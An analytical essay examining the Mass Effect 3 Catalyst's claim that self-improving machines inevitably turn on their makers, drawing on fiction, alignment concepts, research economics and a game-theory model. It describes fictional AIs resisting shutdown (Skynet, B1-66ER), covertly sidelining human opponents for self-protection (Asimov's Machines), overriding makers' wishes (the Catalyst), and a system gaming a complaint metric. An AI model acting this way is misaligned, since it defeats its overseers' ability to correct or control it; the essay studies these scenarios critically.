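# Must created intelligences outgrow and fight their makers? The self-improvement argument and its assumptions

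## What does the argument say?

The self-improvement argument about artificial intelligence is familiar from science fiction and popular debate. According to the argument, people build intelligent machines to make their own lives better, but the benefits reach limits. Only machines that are allowed to improve themselves can get past those limits, and such machines will outgrow the people who built them and end up fighting them. These machines are *synthetic beings*, artificial intelligences with aims of their own. Those who build them are their *makers*, who are often aliens in the stories but are human beings in reality.

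The most compact statement of the argument comes from a video game. BioWare's *Mass Effect 3* (March 2012) is the last game in a trilogy in which the player controls Commander Shepard, a human soldier. Shepard is fighting the Reapers, a fleet of sentient starships that returns every 50,000 years to wipe out the galaxy's advanced civilisations. In the last minutes of the game, Shepard gets within reach of a device that can stop them. The Catalyst, the artificial intelligence that controls the Reapers, then appears in the form of a small boy whom Shepard had earlier failed to rescue, and explains what the Reapers are for.

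The Catalyst tells Shepard that the Reapers are its answer to "chaos", which it says arises because "the created will always rebel against their creators." If Shepard presses it on how the Reapers solve anything, it replies that organics (living beings) create synthetics (machines) "to improve their own existence, but those improvements have limits." To get past those limits, it says, synthetics "must be allowed to evolve", and the evolved machines "must by definition surpass their creators". The Catalyst says the outcome is "conflict, destruction, chaos" and calls it "inevitable".

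### The slogan and the argument

The line about rebellion and the speech about limits are different claims that depend on different evidence.

The line about rebellion is a slogan that states a pattern without explaining it, so only a long record of cases could support it. The Catalyst has watched civilisations come and go for aeons and may have such a record, though Shepard would have to take its word for it. A single lasting peace between makers and their machines would refute the word "always". The speech about limits describes a mechanism, which is supposed to apply even to makers who have never built a thinking machine and have no record to consult. Anyone who wants to reject it has to find the step that fails.

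In the slogan, the machines also start the trouble, since to rebel is to move first against somebody in authority. Either side can start a "conflict", so that word also covers frightened makers attacking their machines, as the makers of the geth, a machine people in the same games, did.

The Catalyst also makes a claim that goes well beyond both: "Without us to stop it, synthetics would destroy all organics." "All organics" includes species that never built a machine. A war between makers and machines could instead end with the machines losing, agreeing to a truce, or leaving. The Catalyst has to believe that all life would be exterminated, since nothing less would begin to justify the Reapers, but it doesn't explain to Shepard how this follows from the speech about limits.

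Commentators tend to discuss only one part of the argument. In *Mass Effect Retrospective 49*, a long and hostile critique of the ending, Shamus (2016) sums up the Catalyst's case as the claim that advanced species inevitably build robots, which inevitably wipe them out. This summary omits limits and self-improvement. TV Tropes, a wiki that catalogues storytelling conventions, does the reverse, using the speech about limits as the motto of a page on machines that are better than people.

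### When the argument entered the game

The slogan was in the game from the start. Jared Baxter quoted it in The Battalion, a student newspaper in Texas, on 4 April 2012, four weeks after the release and before BioWare had delivered the clarification of the ending it had promised angry players. The claim of inevitability was also there, at least in substance. A critique in Kotaku Australia objected that the finale "presents their conflict as inevitable", and Mass Effect Indoctrination (2012), a fan site about the ending, describes that critique as one of the original version.

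The March version seems to have lacked the reasoning in between. Even Rock Paper Shotgun's *What's Right With Mass Effect 3's Ending*, which defends the three choices the game first offered, concedes "a failure to properly define" that the whole story comes down to machines destroying the living.

BioWare released a free expansion of the ending, the Extended Cut, on 26 June 2012. Engadget's *Documenting the changes in Mass Effect 3's Extended Cut DLC* (2012) compared the two versions and reported three main new dialogue options, in which the Catalyst says more about its own nature, the purpose of the Reapers, and the Crucible (the device that can stop them). Giant Bomb, a games wiki, also credits the Extended Cut with letting Shepard ask where the Catalyst came from. A fan's transcript of the extended *Mass Effect 3* conversation contains questions on just those three subjects. The speech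 about limits answers a question about the Reapers, and players hear it only if they ask that question. The argument therefore very probably dates from June 2012.

The evidence for this is circumstantial, and a label in the same transcript complicates it. The transcript gives the speech a second time, as players hear it after finishing a later add-on called *Leviathan*, and labels that version "the original cut". But that version also answers the question about the Reapers, which Engadget counts among the additions, so the label is most likely a mistake.

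If the dating is right, BioWare's writers had their conclusion in March and added the premises in June. A reason found late can still be a good one, but the timing may help explain why the premises are so compressed.

### The premises, stated and unstated

Spread out, the speech contains five premises and a conclusion:

1. Makers build synthetic beings to improve their own lives.
2. The improvements that synthetic beings bring have limits.
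3. Only synthetic beings whose makers allow them to evolve can exceed those limits.
4. Synthetic beings that evolve surpass their makers, by definition.
5. When synthetic beings surpass their makers, conflict follows.
6. Therefore conflict between makers and synthetic beings is inevitable.

The conclusion does not follow from these five alone. The trouble starts with the word "must" in "must be allowed to evolve", which states a condition. Someone who wants to see over a wall must climb it, but this doesn't tell us that anyone will climb. In the same way the third premise tells makers what they would have to do to get more out of their machines, and leaves it open whether they will do it. There are similar gaps further down, and it takes at least five more premises to close them:

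7. Makers will grant the permission.
8. Synthetic beings will use it.
9. The aims of the synthetic beings will diverge from those of their makers.
10. Makers will be unable to correct them.
11. No lasting settlement between the two sides is possible.

The Catalyst comes closest to arguing that makers will let their machines improve themselves when Shepard asks whether destroying the Reapers would end the war. It replies that the peace won't last: "Soon, your children will create synthetics". The Catalyst is predicting that people will keep building machines, which doesn't establish that they will also let the machines improve themselves. Makers who found the machines' limits tolerable could build them without allowing self-improvement. However, if there are many makers, the argument may need only one of them to allow it.

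A machine that is free to rebuild itself also won't necessarily do so. It might have no reason to, or it might have a reason not to, if it suspected that the rebuilt version would no longer care about the same things. The Catalyst does tell Shepard that synthetics "seek perfection through understanding", which is at least part of a motive, but it says this while recommending one of the endings and doesn't connect it with the speech about limits.

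The speech contains nothing about diverging aims, and this is perhaps its largest gap. Greater ability leads to conflict only if the more able party also wants something different. A nurse may remember doses far better than the patient does, and the patient is glad of it, because both want the patient to recover.

If the machine does come to have different aims from its makers, but they can still retrain it or switch it off, the difference is a defect to repair. The makers face an opponent only if correction fails. Opponents with different aims often divide what they want, trade, or keep out of each other's way, so the argument also has to rule out every such arrangement permanently. The Catalyst itself offers Shepard an ending called synthesis, a merger of organic and synthetic life, and promises that the cycle of destruction will then stop. By its own account, then, conflict is inevitable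 only while the two kinds of life remain separate.

The Catalyst tells Shepard that conflict is inevitable, but the argument supports a much weaker conclusion, even for a fairly convinced reader. A reader who finds each of the five unstated premises 90 per cent likely, granted the ones before it, should give all five together a probability of about 59 per cent (0.9^5). This does not make conflict unlikely, and it might also start in other ways, such as makers attacking out of fear before any machine has surpassed them.

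### Four words with more than one meaning

Some of the speech's persuasiveness comes from words that can change meaning between one line and the next.

"Limits" could mean the limits of a tool or the limits of its designers. A dishwasher can't iron a shirt, and nobody would dispute the second premise if it meant only that tools have limits of this kind. But engineers can usually overcome such limits by designing a better tool, which gives them no reason to let machines evolve. The third premise makes sense only if the designers themselves have worked out all they can, so that further progress has to come from a mind better than theirs. That would be a reason to let machines evolve, but it isn't obvious that makers ever reach that limit.

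"Evolve" is used even more loosely. In *Mass Effect 3* the Catalyst says of the Crucible, whose blueprints successive civilisations have revised, that "the design has no doubt evolved", meaning that engineers have redesigned it. It later calls synthesis "the final evolution of all life", which implies that evolution has an endpoint. In dialogue that Mass Effect Indoctrination reproduces, the Catalyst's makers use the verb for the growth of a single mind as it studies the world. None of these is what a biologist means. Natural selection requires a population whose members vary, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of copies, and it preserves whatever gets copied, whether or not anybody wanted it.

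The argument depends on the difference between redesign and natural selection. An engineer who redesigns a delivery drone has a purpose in mind and can discard a version that fails to serve it. A machine that redesigns itself could in principle do the same, keeping its old aims while improving its means. Natural selection requires no purpose. When computer viruses spread because scanners miss them, the ones that are good at surviving persist, even if no one intended that result. Readers who hear "redesign" will readily accept that the machines get more capable, and readers who hear "natural selection" will readily accept that they turn on their makers. The speech uses one word for both processes, though its argument requires both results.

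"Surpass" can mean being better at one task or at nearly everything. If "limits" means the limits of what the makers can do unaided, then a machine that exceeds them surpasses its makers in that respect by definition, as the Catalyst says. But so does a pocket calculator, which is better than its makers at long division, and calculators have not led to war. A machine would frighten Shepard if it were better at everything, or at least at everything that decides who gets their way, such as planning, persuasion, science and fighting. That kind of superiority doesn't follow from any definition. Still, people readily take "surpass" in this wider sense. The TV Tropes page, for example, describes synthetic beings that are stronger, faster and more intelligent than people, better in almost any way, and uses the Catalyst's speech as its motto. The page also says that such machines are just as likely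 to live in harmony with organic beings, so unlike the Catalyst, it separates superiority from conflict.

The remaining term is "conflict", which can mean a conflict of interests or a war. Two people who both want the last seat on a train have a conflict of interests, and they nearly always settle it without fighting. Such conflicts are common between employers and staff or between brothers and sisters, and it would be surprising if makers and synthetic beings had none. War is much rarer and harms whoever wages it. The fifth premise is easy to accept if it refers to conflicts of interests, but the Catalyst pairs it with "destruction" and "chaos", which describe war.

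The Catalyst makes its own, odd distinction between war and destruction. When Shepard points out that a battle is going on outside, it answers that the Reapers are "not interested in war" and compares them to a fire, which burns without being at war with anything. On this view, one side can destroy the other without hostility, simply because the other is in the way of what it does. A settlement with an enemy is at least conceivable, because an enemy wants things and can weigh them up, but it is harder to see what one would offer something that destroys as a fire does.

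### Five concepts from the debate about real AI

People who discuss the argument as a claim about actual machines have more exact terms for several of its steps.

*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems improving AI systems, so that each improvement helps to produce the next. For example, an AI system might write better software for training AI systems, and its makers might use that software to train a successor that writes even better software. A chess program that gets stronger by playing against itself is not an example, because getting better at chess doesn't make it better at building chess programs. Recursive self-improvement is the most useful sense of "evolve" if the limits in question are those of human designers.

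An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid rise in machine capability caused by recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. An explosion is only one possible outcome of recursive self-improvement, and whether it happens depends on how long each round takes. If the first round takes twelve months, the next six, the next three and so on, any number of rounds can fit into two years. But if each round takes twice as long as the one before, the machine keeps improving without an explosion.

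*Alignment* is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its makers want it to pursue. A company might tell its AI system to reduce the number of open complaints because it wants satisfied customers. If the system closes the complaints without answering them, it is misaligned, however efficient it is. According to the ninth premise, on diverging aims, alignment will fail or will not survive the machine's self-improvement.

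The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. A chess program searches for the moves that score best. If the sign of the score is reversed, the same program will search just as skillfully for the fastest way to lose. If the thesis is right, makers cannot assume that intelligence will make a machine either kind or cruel. The thesis therefore leaves the ninth premise possible without making it likely.

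*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that very different goals give reason for the same means, such as self-preservation, resources and greater capability. Someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants to win a yacht race both have reason to stay alive and raise money. Similarly, a machine that cared only about calculating the digits of pi would have some reason to improve itself, which bears on whether synthetic beings will use their permission. It would also have reason to want electricity that its makers are using for something else. The machine need not dislike its makers, and its goal doesn't involve them, which is about as close as the technical vocabulary comes to the Catalyst's fire.

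## What do the stories show about how such conflicts start?

Authors have been writing stories about wars between makers and machines for more than 150 years. Hardly any of these stories follow the steps of the self-improvement argument, although one would expect them to if the argument is right about how such wars begin. To see where each story differs, one can ask whether the makers hit a limit, whether the machines improve themselves, who strikes first and why, and how the war ends.

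### People fighting over machines

Samuel Butler's *Darwin among the Machines*, a half-joking letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863, claimed that people were creating their own successors. The machines he imagines never attack anyone. They feel no jealousy or avarice, and they keep people kindly, much as people keep horses and dogs, because they need humans to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. Butler calls the interests of the two sides inseparable, yet he demands immediate "war to the death" against every machine. In his account, humans start the conflict because they don't want to become the inferior race, even a comfortable one.

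Butler developed the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Its narrator visits a country that has destroyed its machinery, and he translates the treatise that persuaded people there to do it. In *The Book of the Machines*, the first chapter of the translation, the treatise's author says he fears no existing machine, only the speed at which machines are turning into something else. He admits that the most advanced machines are harmless, but he wants to destroy them while people still can.

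Later in the treatise he considers the reply that machines would make good masters and that their desires would never clash with ours badly enough to cause a fight. He doesn't dispute this, but he can't bear the thought that anything might supersede his race. The Erewhonians side with him and destroy every invention of the previous 271 years. The civil war between "machinists" and "anti-machinists" is said to have halved the population, and the anti-machinists win it with the help of several newly invented weapons.

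Hugo de Garis, a researcher who tried to build artificial brains, seriously predicted a similar civil war. His book *The Artilect War* (2005) uses "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", to mean a machine vastly more intelligent than any person. He expects humanity to split into "Cosmists", who see building artilects as humanity's destiny, and "Terrans", who think even a small chance of extermination by artilects is too high. The Terrans would have to attack before the Cosmists finished building them. De Garis expects the war to come late in this century and to kill billions.

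This war could start without any artilects, as long as people believe that artilects are coming. In one respect it is easier to start than the Catalyst's war, because the machines' real aims don't matter. But de Garis has to assume that the two camps won't find a compromise, such as a treaty that permits some machines and bans others. The Erewhonians reached one by agreeing on a cut-off date, although more civil war followed.

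### Servants who refuse

The English word "robot" comes from *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Capek, 1923), a play written in Czech in 1920 and set in an island factory that makes artificial workers out of synthetic flesh. Young Rossum, the engineer who designed them, left out whatever did not contribute to work, so the Robots enjoy nothing and do not mind dying. A Robot costs 150 dollars, replaces two and a half workmen and runs at three-quarters of a cent an hour, including food. Domin, the factory's general manager, expects goods to be practically free within ten years, so that nobody will have to work and people will live only to perfect themselves.

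Capek's makers build synthetic beings to improve their own lives, as in the argument's first premise, but they do not run into a limit. Their only complaint is that Robots feel no pain and carelessly break their fingers in machinery, and Dr Gall, who runs the experimental department, is already working on pain nerves "for industrial reasons". The Robots do not improve themselves either. Domin says that they have an enormously developed intelligence from the start, and for years this causes no trouble beyond an occasional fit in which a Robot throws down its work and gnashes its teeth. The managers call this Robot's Cramp and send the Robot to the stamping mill.

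The Robots' desires change. Helena Glory, a campaigner who came to liberate them but married Domin instead, wishes they were more like human beings, and Gall secretly alters the formula. He changes only a few hundred Robots, but they lead a worldwide revolt. It succeeds easily because people have long used Robots as soldiers and Robots far outnumber humans. The Robots kill everyone except Alquist, the company's builder, because he is a worker. Then they discover that they have lost the formula for making more Robots.

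Superiority does contribute to the conflict in the play. Radius, a Robot whom Gall gave an exceptionally large brain, tells Helena that he wants no master and wants to be master over others. But in the epilogue, when Alquist asks why the Robots killed everyone, one of them answers that those who want to be like people must kill and dominate, and tells him to read history. On this account, the Robots learned conquest from their makers and had no use for it until they had human desires.

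"The Second Renaissance", a two-part animated film from *The Animatrix* (2003), tells how the machines of *The Matrix* came to rule. It opens with B1-66ER, a robot servant who kills his owner to avoid being scrapped. At his trial he says he did not want to die. Governments respond by destroying robots of his kind, along with many others. The survivors found a city, Zero One, where they build better artificial intelligence and sell products so good that human economies suffer. The human nations blockade the city, reject its application to join the United Nations, and finally bomb it. The machines win the war that follows and use their prisoners as a source of power.

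The second half of this story is closer to the Catalyst's speech than most of the other stories are, because the machines improve themselves and surpass their makers, and conflict follows. But the machines keep offering to trade throughout, and the makers can't live with a more successful neighbour.

In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), the war starts with a superior mind's judgement of humanity, while in his sequel, *Terminator 2* (1991), it starts with an attempt to shut that mind down. In the first film, a soldier from the future, Kyle Reese, explains that a defence computer became intelligent, saw all people as a threat and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. In the sequel, the computer, Skynet, has replaced human crews because of its perfect record. It learns at a geometric rate and becomes self-aware, and its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet then fires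 missiles at Russia because it knows that the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies at home.

### Superior machines that do not go to war

Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) clearly describes recursive self-improvement, fifteen years before Good wrote about an intelligence explosion. Mathematicians spend years calculating the design of an artificial brain that can help with such calculations. They use it to design a more complicated brain, then use that one to design the next. After ten such steps they have the Machines, which run the world's economy. Nobody could have designed the tenth brain unaided, and nobody can check its reasoning, so human designers have reached their limit in the sense the argument requires.

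In Asimov's story, small faults appear in the economy, such as a canal falling behind schedule. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, suspects that members of an anti-Machine society are ignoring the Machines' instructions. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines already know this and are letting just enough go wrong to ease these people out of positions of influence. Asimov's robots may not harm a human being, and the Machines have extended this rule to humanity as a whole. They reason that losing them would harm humanity, so they protect themselves even though this slightly harms a few opponents. Byerley finds this horrible, but Calvin finds it rather wonderful because wars can now be avoided and only the Machines are inevitable.

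Nearly everything in the argument is true in this story, including the makers' loss of control, except that the created intelligence's aims do not diverge from its makers' aims. There is no war.

In Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*, which he began publishing in 1973 and completed in 1981, a machine's aims diverge from those of its makers, who cannot correct it, but no war follows. The American military builds a line of ever more intelligent computers to plan its wars. Golem, the fourteenth of its series, finds strategy trivial beside the problems of philosophy and refuses to do the work. The army gives it to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures on the defects of human reason, holding back its own growth for a time so that it can still talk to its audience. Eventually it falls silent, as a more advanced machine, Honest Annie, had done long before.

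### The geth, EDI and the Catalyst

The *Mass Effect* games contain three detailed histories of makers and machines, and each goes differently.

The quarians, an alien people, built the geth as labourers and soldiers about 300 years before the first game. They put in safeguards against self-awareness, but they also linked the geth in a network and kept modifying them to do more. A single geth program is barely cleverer than an animal, but many programs close together reason well, so every geth the quarians added raised the intelligence of the rest. The quarians never decided to let the geth evolve, though the third premise says makers must.

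Eventually the geth began to ask about their own existence and whether they had souls. The quarians took this for a malfunction and ordered a general shutdown. The geth resisted, and most of the quarians died in the war that followed. The survivors fled in a fleet of ships, and the geth let them go. A player's essay on Giant Bomb, *Synthetics vs. Organics, the Catalyst, and Endings (Spoilers)*, attributes the quarians' attack to fear that the geth would destroy them. If so, the quarians believed something very like the Catalyst's argument, and by acting on that belief they brought about the war they expected.

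In the third game the quarians attack again to recover their home planet, and the geth, facing extinction, accept help from the Reapers. Legion, a geth who has fought alongside Shepard, then proposes to copy the Reapers' improvements to all geth, which would make each of them a complete mind. A player who has made the right choices earlier can allow this and persuade the quarian fleet to hold its fire. The geth then welcome the quarians home and help them settle. If the player allows the upgrade but the fleet keeps shooting, the geth destroy the fleet. If the player stops Legion, the quarians destroy the geth.

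The geth have the same new abilities in the first two outcomes and can annihilate their makers in both, but they do so only when their makers are trying to annihilate them.

The story of EDI, the artificial intelligence that runs Shepard's ship, comes closest to following the argument's early premises in order. Cerberus, a human-supremacist organisation, built her partly from Reaper technology and restricted what she could do. When aliens board the ship and carry off the crew, the pilot, Joker, reaches the limit of what he can do alone to save the ship, so he removes the restrictions and gives EDI control. She saves the ship, and afterwards she still takes orders and makes jokes.

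In *Mass Effect 3*, EDI also rewrites herself. She tells Shepard that the Reapers' devotion to their own survival disgusts her, and that she is changing her self-preservation code so she would risk destruction for Joker. This is the reverse of what instrumental convergence predicts, because she uses self-improvement to care less about surviving. Her past is less reassuring, since she started out as a training computer on the Moon that became self-aware and fired on soldiers. She remembers waking up under attack.

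The Catalyst's history gives the best reason in the games to fear machines, and that reason has little to do with self-improvement. According to *Leviathan*, the add-on released in August 2012, an ancient species called the Leviathans once ruled the galaxy and took tribute from lesser species. Those species kept building machines that destroyed them, which deprived the Leviathans of tribute. The Leviathans built an intelligence, the Catalyst, to solve the problem.

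At the end of *Mass Effect 3*, the Catalyst says that it first tried to "establish a connection" between organics and synthetics, but that its efforts always ended in conflict. It then harvested its makers, the Leviathans, and turned them into the first Reaper. They "did not approve", it says, "but it was the only solution". If Shepard has met the surviving Leviathans and accuses the Catalyst of betraying them, it replies that they asked for an end to conflict without seeing that they were part of the problem, and that it is still "only facilitating their request".

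The Catalyst pursued the goal its makers gave it, so by its own account it never rebelled. But it used means they would have forbidden had they thought of them, and nobody could stop it. This failure of alignment illustrates two premises missing from the Catalyst's speech, diverging aims and failed correction. It doesn't support the claim about limits and evolution, because the Leviathans would have been in just as much trouble if their machine had never improved.

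The wars that might support that claim are the ones between the Leviathans' subjects and their machines. They happened long before the games begin, and Shepard hears of them only from the Leviathans and the Catalyst.

### Do the games contradict their own ending?

Many players thought the rest of the Mass Effect series contradicted its ending. Shamus argues this in his critique of the ending. He says the quarians were always the aggressors, and the geth left everyone else alone for centuries until the Reapers arrived. EDI turned out virtuous despite having terrible makers. He adds that the only artificial intelligences that seem to threaten organic life are the ones designed to save it from artificial intelligence.

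The charge is a strong objection to the slogan that the created "will always rebel", but a weaker one to the claim that creating them leads to conflict. The geth may have fought in self-defence, but they still killed most of their makers. In the first game, some geth also chose to join the Reapers in exchange for a better body, though most refused. Someone who predicted a catastrophic war between the quarians and their machines would have been right, though wrong about who would start it.

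Defenders of the ending reply that a few peaceful machines prove nothing about the long run. The Catalyst makes the same argument when it warns Shepard that peace "won't last", and the peace with the geth is very recent when the two meet. Shamus anticipates this reply and objects that an ending should build on what came before, whereas players have to disregard what they have been shown to accept this one. This seems a fair complaint about the storytelling, but it doesn't affect whether the Catalyst is right.

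A reader called Mistwraithe, commenting under the same critique, makes a better case for the Catalyst than the game does. Mistwraithe argues that sooner or later some short-sighted group will build an artificial intelligence with violent aims and give it the means to mine resources and build machines for itself. Mistwraithe also thinks the games should have included at least one machine that wiped out a civilisation. They come fairly close with the zha, a people described by Javik, a survivor of an earlier cycle who joins the crew in another add-on. The zha implanted artificial intelligences in their own bodies, and the implants took control of them. Mistwraithe's argument differs from the Catalyst's, though, because it relies on malice, many makers and a great deal of time rather than on limits and evolution.

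Suppose that the risk of a war between organics and synthetics is 1 per cent in every decade. The chance of getting through a thousand years without one is then about 37 per cent (0.99^100), and the chance of getting through the 50,000 years between two harvests is practically zero. On these assumptions, the peace with the geth is almost no evidence about whether war will eventually come. But if the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every decade, as the two sides get used to each other, the total risk over all future time is only about 2 per cent. The defence therefore depends on the risk never fading away, and nobody in the games gives a reason to believe that it won't.

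The same arithmetic applies to any two neighbours who can fight. In *Mass Effect*, organic species have fought major wars with each other, such as the Krogan Rebellions, and a constant risk would make further wars just as certain. If certainty over 50,000 years justified a harvest, it would also justify one in a galaxy with no machines.

The Catalyst is also in a poor position to know how relations between civilisations and their machines turn out in the long run. It may have good records from before the first harvest, but since it built the Reapers, it has ended every civilisation before it could see the outcome.

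### The pattern across the cases

The table sets out the answers for all eleven cases, with the two *Terminator* films as one.

| Case | Do the makers hit a limit? | Do the machines improve themselves? | Who strikes first, and why? | How does it end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler's letter (1863) | No | No, people improve them | Nobody yet; Butler urges people to, so as not to become inferior | Open; he expects kindly rule by machines |
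| *Erewhon* (1872) | No | No, people improve them | People, for the same reason | People destroy the machines; civil war halves the population |
| Capek's *R.U.R.* (1920) | No | No, Dr Gall alters them | The Robots, once some have human wants | One human being survives |
| "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) | Yes, in designing brains | Yes, with human help | No war; opponents disobey and the Machines sideline them | The Machines run the world |
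| *Golem XIV* (1973–81) | Yes, in strategy | Yes | No war | The machine stops talking |
| *The Terminator* and its sequel (1984, 1991) | Partly; the computer is more reliable | It learns very fast | Skynet, which sees people as a threat (1984); its operators, who try to switch it off (1991) | Nuclear war, then a human resistance |
| "The Second Renaissance" (2003) | No | Yes | A servant, to avoid being scrapped; then human states | The machines win |
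| *The Artilect War* (2005), a forecast | No | Not before the war | Terrans, to stop the Cosmists | Billions of people die |
| The geth | No | Partly, through their network | The quarians, with a shutdown | Peace or the end of one side, as the player decides |
| EDI | Yes, in an emergency | Yes | Nobody, once she is free | She stays loyal |
| The Catalyst | Partly; its makers cannot stop their subjects' wars | Not shown | The Catalyst, carrying out its instructions | Harvests, until Shepard intervenes |

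Only the Skynet of 1984 attacks more or less because it has become a superior mind, and it also sees people as a threat. In four cases (*R.U.R.*, "The Second Renaissance", the geth and the later account of Skynet), the conflict starts with servitude or an attempt to switch off or scrap a machine. In three more (Butler's letter, *Erewhon* and de Garis's forecast), people attack, or want to, before any machine has done anything to them. The Catalyst kills because of the instruction it received. The remaining three cases have no war between makers and machines.

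The stories seldom use the created intelligences' superiority to explain why the fighting starts. Superiority does frighten the makers, as in *Erewhon*, and it often decides who wins. Without it, the quarians would have quickly shut down the geth.

The stories about self-improvement fit the argument even less well. In four cases, machines clearly redesign themselves or help design their successors, not counting machines that only learn or gain from a network. Three of those four are the cases without a war. This probably reflects authors' interests more than how machines would behave. A writer who wants a war can start one quickly with a mistreated servant, while those who work out how a mind might improve itself tend to be curious about what it would think.

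### What stories can test

Counting stories is a poor way to estimate the chance of a war with machines. Authors choose how their stories end, and conflict sells better than peaceful cooperation. They also read one another, so eleven cases amount to far fewer than eleven independent opinions. And when they imagine machines, they borrow from what they know about people. Capek's Robots rise up like exploited workers, and the geth like slaves. A real machine might not resent servitude, because human resentment has a history that a machine need not share. The frequency of slave revolts in fiction is therefore weak evidence that mistreatment is what would provoke real machines.

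A story can still test whether one thing requires another. A single coherent story in which makers and machines fight before the machines have improved themselves refutes the claim that such fights require self-improvement, and *R.U.R.* is such a story. "The Evitable Conflict" and *Golem XIV* are counterexamples to the claim that surpassing the makers is enough to cause a war. They count against the Catalyst's word "inevitable", but not against the more careful claim that war is likely.

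The test is only as good as the story's coherence, and writers sometimes assume the outcome they need. Asimov has his Machines remain devoted to humanity through ten rounds of redesign but doesn't explain how the mathematicians managed it. Golem leaves people in peace because Lem gave it no use for anything they own. A reader who accepts instrumental convergence will doubt that a real machine would be so easily satisfied, since even a machine that only thinks needs electricity.

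## Must makers let their machines improve themselves?

Most makers in these stories never run into a limit, so the stories are weak evidence of what a limit would force makers to do. The argument's second premise is that the improvements have limits, and its third is that only machines allowed to evolve can exceed them. Both have to be tested in other ways, and the result depends on whether the limits are those of a fixed machine or of its designers.

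### What a fixed machine can do

A machine that never changes can still give its makers new things. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5 had designed more efficient quantum circuits for eight computing tasks. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the model proposed a circuit, received feedback from an automated evaluator, and tried again, with no human input between rounds. Some of the final designs improved on published circuits by a factor of ten or more. This procedure improved the circuits from round to round and did not require the model to rebuild itself.

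There will still be problems that a fixed machine can't solve. The usual remedy is to build a better machine, and makers can do that with narrow tools, which are programs that do one job. Chip designers lay out the next generation of chips with software that runs on today's chips and doesn't redesign itself. Narrow tools can even help to improve AI. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, mentions two early cases. Researchers used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks (2016) and a more efficient way to multiply matrices (2022). So if "limits" means the limits of a fixed machine, the second premise is true and the third is false.

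This way out is harder to rely on with a general research model than with chip software. A model that can improve quantum circuits by trial and feedback may be able to use the same method to improve the algorithms that train its successor. Its makers then have to decide each time which job to give it, and improving the training algorithms is worth a great deal of money.

### The rising cost of ideas

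The third premise looks more plausible if the limits are those of human designers. The best-known evidence is in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), which treats long-run growth as the number of researchers multiplied by how productive each one is. If growth holds steady while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be achieving less.

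Their leading example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. One such doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Bloom and his co-authors found a similar decline in research productivity everywhere they looked, across various industries, products and firms. Nintil, a blog that discusses the paper, mentions a follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund that suggests the same is true outside the United States.

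The word "harder" is open to dispute. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the research, objects that steady exponential growth is an odd thing to expect. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 32 million times as dense as at the start, so it is unsurprising that getting from 32 million to 64 million takes more people than getting from one to two. Measured by density added rather than doublings, the average researcher now achieves more than a million times as much as one did at the start.

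On either measure, human designers have kept making progress, but it has taken more and more researchers, which could become a serious problem. If the 18-fold increase over about 45 years continued for another century, the number of researchers would have to grow several hundred times over, and the human population won't grow nearly that fast.

This is a good reason to want machines that do research, but a weaker reason to let them evolve. A hundred thousand copies of a machine that did the work of one competent chip engineer would relieve the shortage, even if the machine were no better than the engineer and never redesigned itself. The third premise depends on there being a problem that no number of human-level researchers could solve, like the tenth brain in Asimov's story. Such problems may well exist, but rising research costs don't show that anybody has reached one.

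### Stopping at enough

Even makers who could get no further without letting their machines improve themselves could stop there. In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of the founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed limits on how smart AI should become relative to people. They wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that they would rather never build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, than build it in a way that gives up human control. They may not keep to this, but it would be a strange thing to write if makers had no choice.

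Stopping AI's improvement would mean giving up possible benefits, and some people feel that loss personally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived just a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Someone with that history and that forecast would want AI to improve much further before stopping.

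Makers who go ahead, then, do so because they want what lies beyond the limit or fear that a rival will get it first. These incentives can make going ahead very likely, but they don't make it necessary, because they can disappear when the benefits and drawbacks change.

### A game with two makers

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (November 2026), Vincent Conitzer uses a game to examine how strong the incentive is to start recursive self-improvement. Two players, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start. A player who starts gains a benefit of 1, and the other player gains nothing from it. Starting also causes expected damage *r*, which both players suffer equally.

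Conitzer first assumes that the risks add up, so each player suffers 2*r* if both go ahead. He then assumes instead that two such processes are no more dangerous than one. The table gives one player's payoff in each situation.

| What happens | Risks add up, r = 1/4 | Risks add up, r = 3/4 | Risks add up, r = 3/2 | Risks do not add up, r = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go ahead | 1/2 | −1/2 | −2 | −1/2 |
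| Only this player goes ahead | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Only the other player goes ahead | −1/4 | −3/4 | −3/2 | −3/2 |
| Neither goes ahead | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the two players' risks add together, a player's best choice doesn't depend on what the other does. Going ahead always brings a gain of 1 and an extra loss of *r*, so it is the better choice whenever *r* is below 1. But it also imposes a loss of *r* on the other player. If both go ahead, each ends up with 1 − 2*r*, which is better than the zero from both abstaining only when *r* is below 1/2.

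At *r* = 1/4, both makers go ahead and both are better off for it, so they "must" do so only in the sense that it is in their interest.

At *r* = 3/4 the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player's sensible choice is to go ahead, and each loses 1/2, although both would have had zero if they had abstained. This is about as close as the game gets to the Catalyst's "must", because a maker who understands the whole situation and would prefer a world without self-improving machines still does better by building one. However, the pressure comes from the lack of an enforceable agreement, not from the limits of machines. Going ahead is better than abstaining by only 1/4, so a legal fine of more than 1/4 for going ahead would reverse each player's choice.

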